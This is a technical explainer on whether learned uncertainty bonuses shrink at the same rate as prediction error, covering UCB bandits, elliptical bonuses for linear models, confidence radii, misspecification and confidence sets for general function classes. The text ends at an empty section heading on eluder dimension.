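# Whether learned uncertainty bonuses shrink in step with prediction error on unseen inputs as training data grows

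## What an uncertainty bonus is and what it should match

An uncertainty bonus is a number that estimates how far off a machine-learning model's prediction may be. A decision-making algorithm can add the bonus to a predicted reward to make little-known options more likely to be chosen, or subtract it to steer the choice towards familiar ones. Researchers also use bonuses to pick the examples most worth labelling. All of these uses need a bonus that is large where the model's error is large and that shrinks as more data reduces the error. Mathematicians can prove that a bonus behaves this way for some simple models. For neural networks the evidence is mostly experimental, and its interpretation depends a good deal on how "error" and "unseen" input are defined.

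### A choice between options with unequal records

Suppose a news site has three headlines for one story and wants to show the one that readers rate highest. Ratings scatter around each headline's true average with a standard deviation of 1. Headline A averages 3.50 over 400 ratings, B averages 3.45 over 100, and C averages 3.30 over 4. A site that always shows the current leader will probably stay with A and never find out whether C's four ratings were low by chance.

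If the site adds to each average a bonus of 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, A's total is 3.60, B's is 3.65 and C's is 4.28, so the site shows C next. If C's average stays at 3.30 as more ratings come in, its total drops below A's at its 44th rating.

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and they call the rule of picking the highest total the upper confidence bound, or UCB. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives two reasons why an option can win under this rule, either of which makes it worth trying: its average is high, or it has rarely been tried. The bonus also limits the loss from a wrong pick. Suppose every option's true value lies within one bonus of its average. The best option's total is then at least its true value, and the chosen option's total is at least as high. The chosen option's true value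 is at most twice its bonus below its total, so the loss on that pick is at most twice that bonus. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this limit as the width of the confidence interval. The argument fails if the bonus is smaller than the error in the average.

Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a sequence of actions by trial and error, uses the same device. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) writes the agent's reward as e + i, where e comes from the environment and i is a bonus that should be higher in new situations than in familiar ones. Offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed log of past decisions, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) names the log's limited coverage as one of the field's basic difficulties. A cautious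 algorithm subtracts the bonus from each option's estimated value and picks the option with the highest result, called the lower confidence bound. Its loss is then at most twice the bonus of the best option, so it does well if the log covers good decisions, even if it covers little else. In active learning, a model selects the examples that people should label next, and only the order of the bonuses matters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) also lists experimental design and deciding when to ask for human oversight as uses.

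### What counts as error

The true expected value at an input is the average outcome of observing that input over and over. Prediction error is the distance between the model's prediction and this value. Label noise is the scatter of single outcomes around the true value. For headline C, the prediction error is the distance between the model's prediction of 3.30 and C's unknown true average, and the label noise is the disagreement among readers.

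When testing a bonus, the true expected value is usually unknown, so the evaluator can compare predictions only with single outcomes. The average squared gap between outcome and prediction equals the noise variance plus the squared prediction error. With a noise variance of 1 and a prediction error of 0.1, that is 1.01. Halving the prediction error lowers it only to 1.0025. A bonus that follows the prediction error perfectly would therefore look almost unrelated to these gaps.

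Excess error is the loss a model suffers at an input beyond that of the best possible predictor, so it leaves out the loss due to noise. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) calls the best predictor's loss the Bayes risk and treats it as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself. The excess then measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. With squared loss, excess error is exactly the square of the prediction error, so an error of 0.1 gives an excess of 0.01. Language models predict a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training penalises them by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual one. For that loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues equate excess error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how much two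 distributions differ.

A bonus should follow epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty. In Burda and colleagues' "noisy TV" example, an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next gets stuck in front of a screen of static, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends partly on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die, whose roll is random for a model that does not follow its motion but in principle predictable for one that does.

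Mean squared prediction error is squared bias plus variance. If the model were retrained many times, each time on a fresh training set, bias would be the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and variance would be the spread of its predictions around that average. Many practical bonuses measure only some form of spread, so they miss bias. One example is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of networks trained separately on the same task.

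Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the effect on a synthetic curve that wiggles sharply on the left, where the data has almost no noise, and is smooth on the right. An ensemble of small networks misses the wiggles because regularization, the pressure in training towards simpler functions, smooths them away. All the members miss them in much the same way, so the ensemble's epistemic estimate stays low where its predictions are wrong. The networks' estimates of label noise also include part of their own error. The ensemble's spread misses some of the variance too. They trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated datasets and found more variation than a ten-member ensemble shows on a single dataset, because the members of such an ensemble start from different random points but train on the same data.

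### Two kinds of unseen input

An unseen input can be a new sample from the same source as the training data, such as another photograph from the same camera. More data from that source generally reduces the error on such inputs, and the bonus should shrink with it. An unseen input can also be off-support, meaning that the source never produces inputs of its kind. More data from the source may not reduce the error on these inputs at all.

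Young (2026) gives a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs are of type 0 or type 1, and all training data is of type 0, with labels that are fair coin flips. Every type-1 input has the same label, set in advance by a single hidden toss of a fair coin. Type-0 data gives no information about that toss, so the uncertainty about a type-1 label stays at one bit (log 2 in Young's natural units) however much type-0 data is added. One labelled type-1 example removes all of it. Calibration tests do not reveal the problem, because the hidden coin is fair and a predictor that answers "50 percent" for type 1 passes every one.

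In practice, the boundary between on-support and off-support inputs is gradual. Young also lets a small share of the training data be of type 1 and finds that the number of examples needed grows as one over that share. If one example in 10,000 is of type 1, a training set of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, so type 1 inputs are effectively off-support at that size.

A bonus that matches the error should shrink on fresh draws and hold steady on off-support inputs during the same training run. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the hoped-for behaviour with a model that learns a sine wave between −π and π and becomes more uncertain outside that range. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested a number of methods on two-class problems. On points away from the training data, however, all the deep-learning methods but one gave an uncertainty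 of about zero at every training-set size, which is safe only if the prediction there happens to be right.

### Coverage, ranking and rate

Three tests cover most of what people want from a bonus.

Coverage means that the bonus is at least as large as the prediction error, usually with some stated probability such as 95 percent. UCB and its cautious offline counterpart both depend on it. The percentage is normally an average over inputs, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to each input separately. A bonus can cover 95 percent of inputs and be too small for all of the rare 5 percent, which tend to be the ones that matter for exploration. They also note that a method with biased predictions can still have correct coverage if its intervals are wide enough.

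Ranking means that inputs with larger bonuses have larger errors. The common measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the bonuses with the order of the errors and ignores their size. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) pairs it with a calibration error that measures size instead of order, by sorting the inputs into 15 bins by predicted uncertainty and comparing the predicted variance in each bin with the squared error. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against Spearman's correlation and recommends AUSE, which removes the most uncertain inputs step by step and measures how quickly the error on the rest falls.

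Matching in rate means that the bonus and the error fall at the same speed as data grows. On a log-log plot, a quantity that falls as a power of the number of examples is a straight line whose slope is the power. The bonus matches the error in rate if their lines are parallel. A constant gap between the lines is harmless, since a single multiplier removes it at every dataset size.

A method can pass one test and fail another. A bonus of 1,000 at every input covers almost any error but doesn't rank the inputs. A bonus equal to one hundredth of the true error ranks the inputs perfectly and shrinks at the right rate, but it never covers the error. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) gives the realistic example of temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident classifiers that divides all the output scores by one constant. This changes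 calibration but not the ranking of inputs by the classifier's own confidence.

### The mean of n noisy readings

The simplest model with an uncertainty bonus is an average, which predicts a quantity by taking the mean of n independent readings. If each reading has noise of standard deviation 1, the sum of the readings has variance n, so their mean has variance n/n² = 1/n. The standard error, or typical size of the mistake, is the square root of this variance, which is 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.05 at n = 400. If the noise is normal, the average absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard error, or 0.080 at n = 100 and 0.040 at n = 400. The mean then falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95 percent of the time, so a 95 percent bonus is 0.196 at n = 100 and 0.098 at n = 400. The bonus is about 2.5 times the average error at every n.

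This bonus passes on coverage and rate by construction, but on ranking only on average. If one quantity is estimated by the mean of 100 readings and another by the mean of 400, the first estimate has the larger error only about 70 percent of the time, because each error is partly due to chance. Even an ideal bonus will therefore have a rank correlation with individual errors well below 1.

The table compares this bonus with two others that match it at 100 readings, after which one falls faster and the other more slowly. Each percentage is the chance that the bonus covers the error.

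| Readings | Average error | Bonus 1.96/√n | Bonus 19.6/n | Bonus 0.62/n^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.196 (95%) | 0.196 (95%) | 0.196 (95%) |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.098 (95%) | 0.049 (67%) | 0.139 (99.4%) |
| 1,600 | 0.020 | 0.049 (95%) | 0.012 (38%) | 0.098 (99.99%) |

All three bonuses fall as n rises, so they rank options identically and a test of ranking alone could not tell them apart. But they differ a lot in use. Suppose the site's best headline is well known and another is truly 0.1 worse. Ignoring luck in the worse headline's average, the site keeps trying it until its bonus drops below 0.1. That takes about 384 showings with 1.96/√n, nearly 1,480 with the slow bonus and only 196 with the fast one. After 196 showings, however, the fast bonus covers the error just 84 percent of the time, so a good headline with an unlucky start is more likely to be dropped permanently.

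A guarantee that covers many options at once requires a larger multiplier. Raising it from 1.96 to about 3.48 is enough to cover 100 averages simultaneously with 95 percent probability. The bonus is then about 4.4 times the average error at every n, so the two still shrink at the same rate.

Bias does more harm. Suppose the model makes one shared prediction for morning and evening readers, but the two groups' true averages lie 0.05 above and below it. The bonus of 1.96/√n still shrinks as the number of ratings n grows, while the error for a morning reader levels off at 0.05. Coverage falls from 92 percent at 100 ratings to 83 percent at 400 and about 0.1 percent at 10,000.

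### Variances fall as 1/n and bonuses as 1/√n

Some researchers report variances and others report quantities in the units of the prediction. The two fall at different rates even when the uncertainty estimates are correct. Going from 100 readings to 400 divides the variance by four but the standard error by two, so a variance that falls as 1/n matches an error that falls as 1/√n. Taking the square root of the variance makes the two comparable and halves the variance's slope on the logarithmic plot.

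Burda and colleagues mention that earlier exploration research used both 1/n and 1/√n as bonuses, where n is the visit count, the number of times the agent has been in a given situation. Both make new situations more attractive than old ones, but only 1/√n shrinks at the same rate as the error of an average.

Information-based measures, common in deep learning, split a prediction's total entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that such measures of disagreement behave like variances when the predictions are close together, so their slopes also need halving. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) takes 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, as the classical rate for the epistemic part in models whose parameters the data can determine, and reports that deep networks follow power laws with a range of other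 exponents. If its plots show an epistemic slope of −0.5, the matching bonus falls only as N^(−1/4), like the slow column in the table. Whether that is too slow depends on the slope of the network's actual error, which has to be measured separately.

Most models have no obvious n, as an average does, because their inputs rarely repeat exactly. In a linear model, the elliptical bonus replaces 1/n with a measure of how little information the past data provides about the input, then takes the square root as before.

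## Proofs about linear models

A linear model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight and adds up the results. For a headline, the features might be its length, its topic and whether it is a question. If x is the list of features and θ the list of true weights, the true expected value is x'θ. Since all headlines share the same weights, ratings of one headline also give information about others. Mathematicians can prove most of the important properties of the elliptical bonus for linear models.

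### From ridge regression to the bonus

Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights small where the data says little about them. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹X'y, with Λ = X'X + λI.

The rows of X are the past inputs, and y is the vector of their outcomes. I is the identity matrix, so Λ is the sum of the outer products of the past inputs with themselves, with λ added to each diagonal entry.

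Suppose the outcomes really are linear, so that y = Xθ + η, where η is noise with standard deviation σ. Substituting this into the solution gives the prediction error at any input x:

x'θ̂ − x'θ = x'Λ⁻¹X'η − λx'Λ⁻¹θ.

The part with η comes from noise, and the part with λ is the bias that the penalty introduces by pulling the weights towards zero. The noise part has variance σ²x'Λ⁻¹X'XΛ⁻¹x. Since X'X is Λ without the penalty, this variance is at most σ²x'Λ⁻¹x. The standard deviation is therefore at most σ√(x'Λ⁻¹x), which is the elliptical bonus before any multiplier. The bonus is called elliptical because inputs with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse around the origin.

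If the only feature is a constant 1, then Λ = n + λ and the bonus is σ/√(n + λ), the standard error of an average of n + λ observations. If each option has its own feature, the bonus for an option tried N times is σ/√(N + λ), so count-based bonuses are a special case of the elliptical bonus.

The bonus depends on which inputs the model has seen, the penalty and the noise level, but not on the outcomes y. In active learning, a researcher can therefore compute how much a label would shrink the bonus before paying for the label. It also means that the bonus does not change if the outcomes turn out not to be linear.

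### In the Bayesian version the match is exact

A Bayesian linear model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen without using any data. Suppose each true weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, and the noise is normal too. The posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, is then normal with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹. The model's prediction at x is the ridge prediction, and its posterior variance is σ²x'Λ⁻¹x, the square of the elliptical bonus.

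The expected squared error can be worked out from the two parts of the error above. The noise contributes σ²x'Λ⁻¹X'XΛ⁻¹x. Averaged over the prior, the squared bias is λ² × (σ²/λ) × x'Λ⁻²x, or σ²λx'Λ⁻²x. Adding them gives

σ²x'Λ⁻¹(X'X + λI)Λ⁻¹x = σ²x'Λ⁻¹x,

because the bracket is Λ itself. So the posterior variance equals the expected squared error at every input and every dataset size. The bonus passes all three tests (coverage at the stated probability, ranking on average, and rate) by construction.

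The equality holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, but it can be far off for a single problem. For example, with one constant feature and σ = λ = 1, a typical weight under the prior has size about 1. If the true weight is 10, the bonus before any data is 1 and the error is 10. After 99 readings, the bonus is 0.1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.14. After 9,999 readings, both are 0.010. More data corrects a bad prior only for the weights that the data measures.

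The algebra also applies to kernel ridge regression, which can have infinitely many features. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) points out that this method gives the same prediction as the mean of a Gaussian process, the Bayesian model for whole functions. Researchers also apply the algebra to neural networks by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. Rosso and colleagues confirm that the posterior variance of such a linearised network approaches the 1/N trend as data grows. This result covers only the variance, and the error follows it if the linear approximation describes the truth well.

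### The bonus falls direction by direction

Suppose a linear model has two features, λ = 1 and σ = 1, and all 99 past inputs are (1, 0). Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the radius-free bonus (the bonus before any multiplier) is 1/√100 = 0.1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). With 399 such inputs, the bonus falls to 0.05 at (1, 0) but stays at 1 at (0, 1). It should stay at 1 there, because these inputs contain no information about the second weight.

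An input that mixes the two directions gets a bonus in between. At the diagonal input (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1, the bonus after the first 99 samples is √((0.01 + 1)/2), or 0.71. After another 99 samples at (0, 1), both diagonal entries of Λ are 100, and the diagonal input has a bonus of 0.1 although the model has never seen it. If the true function is linear, this small bonus is justified, because the two weights determine the function's value at every input. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs*, describe this as the special advantage of linear classes, where samples that span the input space give a guarantee on the prediction error everywhere in it. They add that generalisation is much more complicated for non-linear functions.

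For linear models, a new input is off-support if it has a component along some direction that the data never covers. If the true weight along that direction is 0.3, ridge regression estimates it as 0, so the error there stays at 0.3 and the bonus stays at 1 as data accumulates in other directions.

Deep reinforcement learning uses the same formula on features that a network learns. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) test an exploration bonus called E3B, which equals x'Λ⁻¹x for each new observation, with Λ reset at the start of every episode. They note that in grid navigation this approximates a count of visits to each position. E3B leaves out the square root, so its bonus falls roughly as 1/N at a position visited N times and does not estimate the error.

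### A multiplier that holds for every input at once

The radius-free bonus gives the typical size of the error, but UCB requires an upper bound on the error that holds for all inputs and at all times, on data the algorithm itself chose.

The last condition complicates the analysis because a site that stops showing a headline after an unlucky run of ratings never collects the ratings that would have corrected the average. The averages of abandoned headlines are therefore too low more often than too high. The usual formulas for independent data don't account for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list several earlier papers that wrongly used these formulas, and prove a bound that allows each input to depend on everything before it.

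Their proof starts from the error formula and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists. At any x, the absolute error is at most

√(x'Λ⁻¹x) × (√(η'XΛ⁻¹X'η) + √λ‖θ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Only the factor √(x'Λ⁻¹x) depends on the input, so a limit on the bracket is a limit for every input simultaneously. The authors show that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n at once, the bracket is no larger than the confidence radius

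β = σ√(d log((1 + nL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

The terms are as follows.

- σ is the noise level. The noise doesn't have to be normal, but its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with this standard deviation.
- d is the number of features. Noise can push the estimate in d directions, and the radius allows for all of them.
- L is the maximum length of an input, and nL²/λ compares the total amount of data with the penalty. It enters through a logarithm and makes the radius grow slowly with n.
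- δ is the allowed probability of failure, also inside the logarithm, so asking for 99.9 percent in place of 95 costs little.
- S is an upper limit on the length of θ that the user has to supply. √λ·S covers the bias from the penalty.

The confidence set is the ellipsoid of weights within radius β of θ̂ in the Λ-norm, and β√(x'Λ⁻¹x) is the largest amount by which the prediction at x under any weights in the set can differ from the prediction under θ̂.

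### What the guarantee does to the rate

With d = 10, σ = L = λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 10.95 at n = 1,000 and 13.05 at n = 100,000. If the inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over the ten directions, √(x'Λ⁻¹x) falls about tenfold between those sizes, from 0.0995 to 0.0100, and the error falls with it. The bonus falls about 8.4-fold, from 1.09 to 0.13. It shrinks more slowly than the error, but only by a logarithmic factor, and the difference in slope would be hard to see on a log-log plot.

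The bonus's size is a bigger problem than the rate at which it shrinks. At n = 1,000 the bonus is 1.09, nearly 14 times the average absolute error of about 0.08. Since S = L = 1, every true value lies between −1 and 1, so a bonus this large rules out almost none of the possible values.

Most of that factor comes from d. For a single input fixed in advance, the noise affects the prediction along only one direction, and the error is about the size of the bonus without the radius. The radius has to cover the input for which the noise happens to be worst. With fixed training inputs and little effect from the penalty, η'XΛ⁻¹X'η averages about dσ², so the worst error is about √d times the typical one, before any allowance for the confidence level or n. With 1,000 features instead of 10, the radius at n = 1,000 would be about 100.

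The size of the multiplier depends on what the bound has to cover. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses an algorithm that works in phases and, before each phase, fixes how many times it will try each option. The data within a phase is therefore not adaptive, and the multiplier for one input is σ√(2 log(1/α)), with a failure probability of 2α. This multiplier does not depend on d. The table applies this and the other bounds to the same ten-feature example.

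| What the multiplier covers | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | Fall in the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.80 | 0.80 | about 10-fold |
| One input fixed in advance, 95% | 2.72 | 2.72 | about 10-fold |
| 1,000 inputs fixed in advance, 95% | 4.60 | 4.60 | about 10-fold |
| All inputs and all n, adaptive data, exact Λ | 8.22 | 10.90 | 7.5-fold |
| The same, simplified formula above | 10.95 | 13.05 | 8.4-fold |
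| The same, bound from 2008 | 386 | 619 | 6.2-fold |

The row "exact Λ" uses a version of the theorem that replaces the logarithm of n with the determinant of the actual Λ. Its values are smaller at both sizes, though they grow a little faster. The last row is a bound by Dani and colleagues that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote for comparison. The model, data and errors are the same in all six rows, so bonuses of 1.09 and 38 differ only in how tight the proven bounds are. The level of a theoretical bonus is therefore poor evidence about the level of the error.

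Some of the excess is unavoidable. An earlier version of the 2011 work, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), notes that the log n factor in the general bound cannot be removed. Lower bounds on interval width tend to rely on adaptive data. In the construction in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021), all but one coordinate of each input follow a fixed plan, and the remaining one depends on past outcomes in a way chosen to make estimation as hard as possible. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) proves a lower bound on the width of such intervals for kernel models in terms of the information gain, which measures how much n observations can reveal about the function.

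Typical problems are probably easier than these constructions. Linear Thompson sampling draws random weights from the posterior and picks the best option under them, and its theory calls for an inflated posterior. *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms* takes the algorithm's strong practical results as a sign that the inflation may be unnecessary in most problem instances. It is therefore sensible for practitioners to treat β as a constant to tune. They lose the proof of coverage, but the bonus then falls at the same rate as the error.

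### The elliptical potential lemma

The proofs that UCB works for linear models need to know that the bonuses become small. They rely on the elliptical potential lemma, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace back to work from 1979. Write b for the radius-free bonus, with σ = 1, of an input just before the model observes its outcome. Over n rounds,

sum of min(1, b²) ≤ 2 log(det Λ / det λI) ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

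The proof tracks the determinant of Λ, which is roughly the squared volume of what the model has explored. Adding an input to Λ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + b², and the determinant cannot exceed (λ + nL²/d)^d, so the number of large bonuses is limited. In the ten-feature example with n = 1,000, the determinant can reach at most 101¹⁰. Each round with b of at least 0.5 multiplies it by at least 1.25, so there can be at most 206 such rounds.

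The sum of b² is at most 92 over 1,000 rounds and 184 over 100,000, so the average b is at most 0.30 and 0.043, respectively. Since the loss on a pick is at most twice the full bonus β·b, cumulative regret after n rounds grows at most as d√n, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large. In the example, the worst possible loss per round is 2, and the upper bound on the average loss is 1.12 at n = 100,000 and about 0.16 at n = 10 million.

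This lemma limits the bonuses only at the inputs the algorithm chose, at the time it chose them. In the earlier example with 99 samples at (1, 0), the squared bonuses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to 5.2, which is within the lemma's limit of 2 log 100, or 9.2. The bonus at (0, 1) is still 1. UCB can still work, because it will try such an input if its reward might be high, but training on a fixed dataset provides no way to collect the missing data.

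The lemma is also pure algebra about the inputs. It holds whatever the outcomes are, including when the truth is nowhere near linear.

### When the truth is not linear

A model is misspecified when no function in its class equals the true one. Suppose the true value is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, and we fit a straight line to inputs spread evenly over that range. By symmetry the best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. The true value at x = 1 is 1, so the error there approaches 2/3 as the training data grows.

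The line has two features, the constant 1 and x. For large n, the bonus at x = 1 without the radius factor is 2/√n, which gives 0.2 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 10,000. At n = 10,000 the error is more than 30 times the bonus, and the ratio grows with every further sample.

| At x = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error from misfit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Radius-free bonus | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Bonus with the 2011 radius | 1.0 | 0.12 |

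The last row uses λ = S = 1, L² = 2 and δ = 0.05. The large multiplier keeps the bonus at or above the error until about n = 250. The bonus also ranks some inputs in the wrong order. It is larger near x = 0.58, where the fitted line crosses the parabola and the error is zero, than at x = 0, where the error is 1/3.

Estimating the noise from the data would not help much. The misfit adds 0.09 on average to the squared gap between outcome and prediction, so the estimated σ would rise from 1 to about 1.04, and the bonus would still fall as 1/√n.

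The training data covers x = 1 as well as it can cover an endpoint, and the misfit alone causes a root-mean-square error of about 0.30 on new inputs from the same distribution. So a linear model's bonus can become badly overconfident even on ordinary test data.

### How large the damage can be

Lattimore and colleagues study the case where the true value is within ε of some linear function at every input. If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, then under reasonable conditions the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. The misfit therefore adds at most order ε to the root-mean-square error.

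When the best linear model in d features is off by up to ε, the least-squares estimate can be off by about √d times as much at the worst input. With well-chosen training inputs and no noise, its error is at most ε(1 + √(2d)) everywhere, which is 0.27 for ε = 0.05 and d = 10. This takes only about 4d log log d + 16 distinct training inputs, however many possible inputs there are.

They also prove that one cannot do much better in general. High-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. The proof gives each option one of these directions as its features, and makes one secret option worth 1 and all the others 0. A linear function pointing at the secret option is 1 there and nearly 0 elsewhere, so the true values are within ε of linear. But trying any other option only rules that option out, so on average a learner has to go through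 half the list. With ε = 0.1 and a million options, this construction needs only about 11,000 features, and a learner needs about 500,000 tries to get an error close to ε.

A smaller example from the same paper shows the standard bonus leading to a wrong decision. The true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, there is no noise, and the misfit ε is 0.1. For a long time the only available inputs are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Their linear values are 0.05 and −0.05, but the misfit shifts them to −0.05 and 0.05, so the model learns the weights −0.5 and 0.5. It must then choose between (2, 1), which is worth 0.5, and (0, 0), which is worth nothing. It predicts −0.5 for (2, 1), so a misfit of 0.1 on the short inputs has produced an error of 1 on this longer one. The elliptical bonus for (2, 1) is tiny because the model has plenty of data along both axes, so UCB picks (0, 0) in every remaining round.

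### Enlarging the bonus

The usual fix is to add a term for the misfit. Lattimore and colleagues add ε times the sum of |x'Λ⁻¹X_s| over all past inputs X_s. Each term in the sum is the size of the change in the prediction at x per unit change in one past outcome, so the full added term is the most the prediction could shift if every outcome had an error of size ε.

In the parabola example, the best ε for a straight line is 0.5, and the extra term at x = 1 is about 0.83 for any large n. The repaired bonus therefore levels off above the error of 0.67, as it should. Simpler versions use a single number for all inputs. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) adds the misfit limit times √d to the confidence radius.

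Both repairs require knowing ε, which the bonus formula cannot determine. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms* also proves that knowing a problem is misspecified, without a limit on how badly, is effectively the same as having no linear structure. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could do as well without knowing ε when the available options change from round to round. Foster and colleagues answered this in 2020 with a bound on expected regret, according to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026). Their algorithm makes good decisions without knowing ε, but that does not mean it reports the correct error at each input.

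Even when ε is known, a bonus that never falls below some level can keep a UCB algorithm exploring forever, and the regret includes a term that grows in proportion to n. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that such a term is unavoidable when the misfit can be as large as ε at any input.

They then weaken the condition, so that the misfit at an option can be at most a fraction ρ of how much worse that option is than the best one. If the best headline is worth 4.0 and another 3.0, then ρ = 0.1 allows a misfit of 0.1 on the worse one and none on the best. Under this condition the standard algorithm, with its usual bonus, keeps its regret near √n, provided ρ is small enough (of order 1/(d√log n)). So a bonus can fail to cover the error at poor options and still lead to good decisions. The condition is still demanding,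 and the parabola fails it for every ρ below 1. The parabola's best options are at the two ends of the range, where no misfit is allowed, so the line has to be flat at 1. Its misfit at every other option then equals the full gap between that option and the best.

A more direct fix is to add the missing feature. With x² as a third feature, the model can represent the true function, and the radius-free bonus at x = 1 becomes 3/√n, or 0.3 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 10,000. This is 1.5 times the straight line's bonus, and the error now falls at the same rate. Usually nobody knows which feature is missing, so the natural step is to use a much richer class of functions. The functions that fit the data then no longer form an ellipsoid, and the bonus has to come from their width, the largest gap between any two of them at the input.

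## Proofs about general function classes

Non-linear function classes rarely have a formula for the width, so the proofs work directly with the set of functions that fit the data. The resulting bonus still bounds the error under fairly mild conditions, but proving how fast it shrinks is much harder.

### The functions that still fit

Suppose a model predicts the average rating of three headlines, and only three functions are possible. Headlines 1 and 2 have 100 ratings each, and headline 3 has none. The last column of the table gives each function's sum of squared differences from the best-fitting function f̂ over all 200 ratings.

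| Function | Headline 1 | Headline 2 | Headline 3 | Total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̂ | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| g | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| h | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9 |

If the confidence radius β is 2, the confidence set contains every function whose total is at most β² = 4, which includes g but not h. The width is 0.1 at headline 1 and 0.8 at headline 3. With 500 ratings each and the same best fit, g's total would be 5, so the set would exclude g too. The width at headline 3 would then fall to 0, even though that headline had no ratings.

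For any class, the confidence set contains the functions f for which the sum of (f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))² over the past inputs is at most β². The width at x is the largest value of f(x) − f'(x) over all pairs of functions f and f' in the set. If the true function is in the set, the prediction error cannot exceed the width at any input, because f̂ is also in the set.

In a linear class, the total squared gap is (θ − θ̂)'X'X(θ − θ̂), and adding the ridge penalty makes the confidence set the ellipsoid used to derive the elliptical bonus. The width at an input is the largest difference between the predictions of any two functions in this set. Those two functions lie on opposite sides of f̂, and each differs from it by the elliptical bonus, so the width is exactly twice the bonus.

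### How large the radius has to be

Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013), derive a radius that works for almost any class. They prove that a fixed wrong function is unlikely to fit the noisy outcomes much better than the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its squared loss is never lower than the true function's loss plus half the total squared gap between the two, minus 4σ² log(1/δ). The best fit f̂ has a loss no higher than the true function's, so its gap from the truth can be at most 8σ² log(1/δ). Since the data determines which function becomes f̂, the bound has to hold for every function in the class at once. For a finite class F this gives

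β² = 8σ² log(|F|/δ).

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.025, β is 9.2 for a thousand functions and 11.8 for a million. For an infinite class, the covering number N replaces |F|. N is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a small distance α of at least one of them at all inputs.

GFUCB, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, shows how the covering number affects a bonus. It plays M bandit problems at once, all assumed to be linear in the same k unknown features. Its squared confidence radius, β², is of order Mk + log N, where N is the covering number of the class of possible feature functions. Solving the tasks separately would make β² of order M log N. With ten tasks, ten features and log N = 10,000, sharing the features makes the radius about three times smaller. GFUCB never computes a separate bonus. It searches the confidence set for the function and the actions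 that together give the highest predicted reward, which favors actions with a large width.

For a neural network, log N is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For a network with 100,000 weights between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most 1 per unit change in the weights, β² is about 11 million when σ = 1 and α is one millionth. If all the data consists of ratings of one input, the width there can be as large as 2β/√n, so guaranteeing a width of 1 takes about 44 million ratings. The average of that many ratings typically has an error of about 0.0001. In this example the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error, 1/√n, but is thousands of times larger.

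### Eluder dimension

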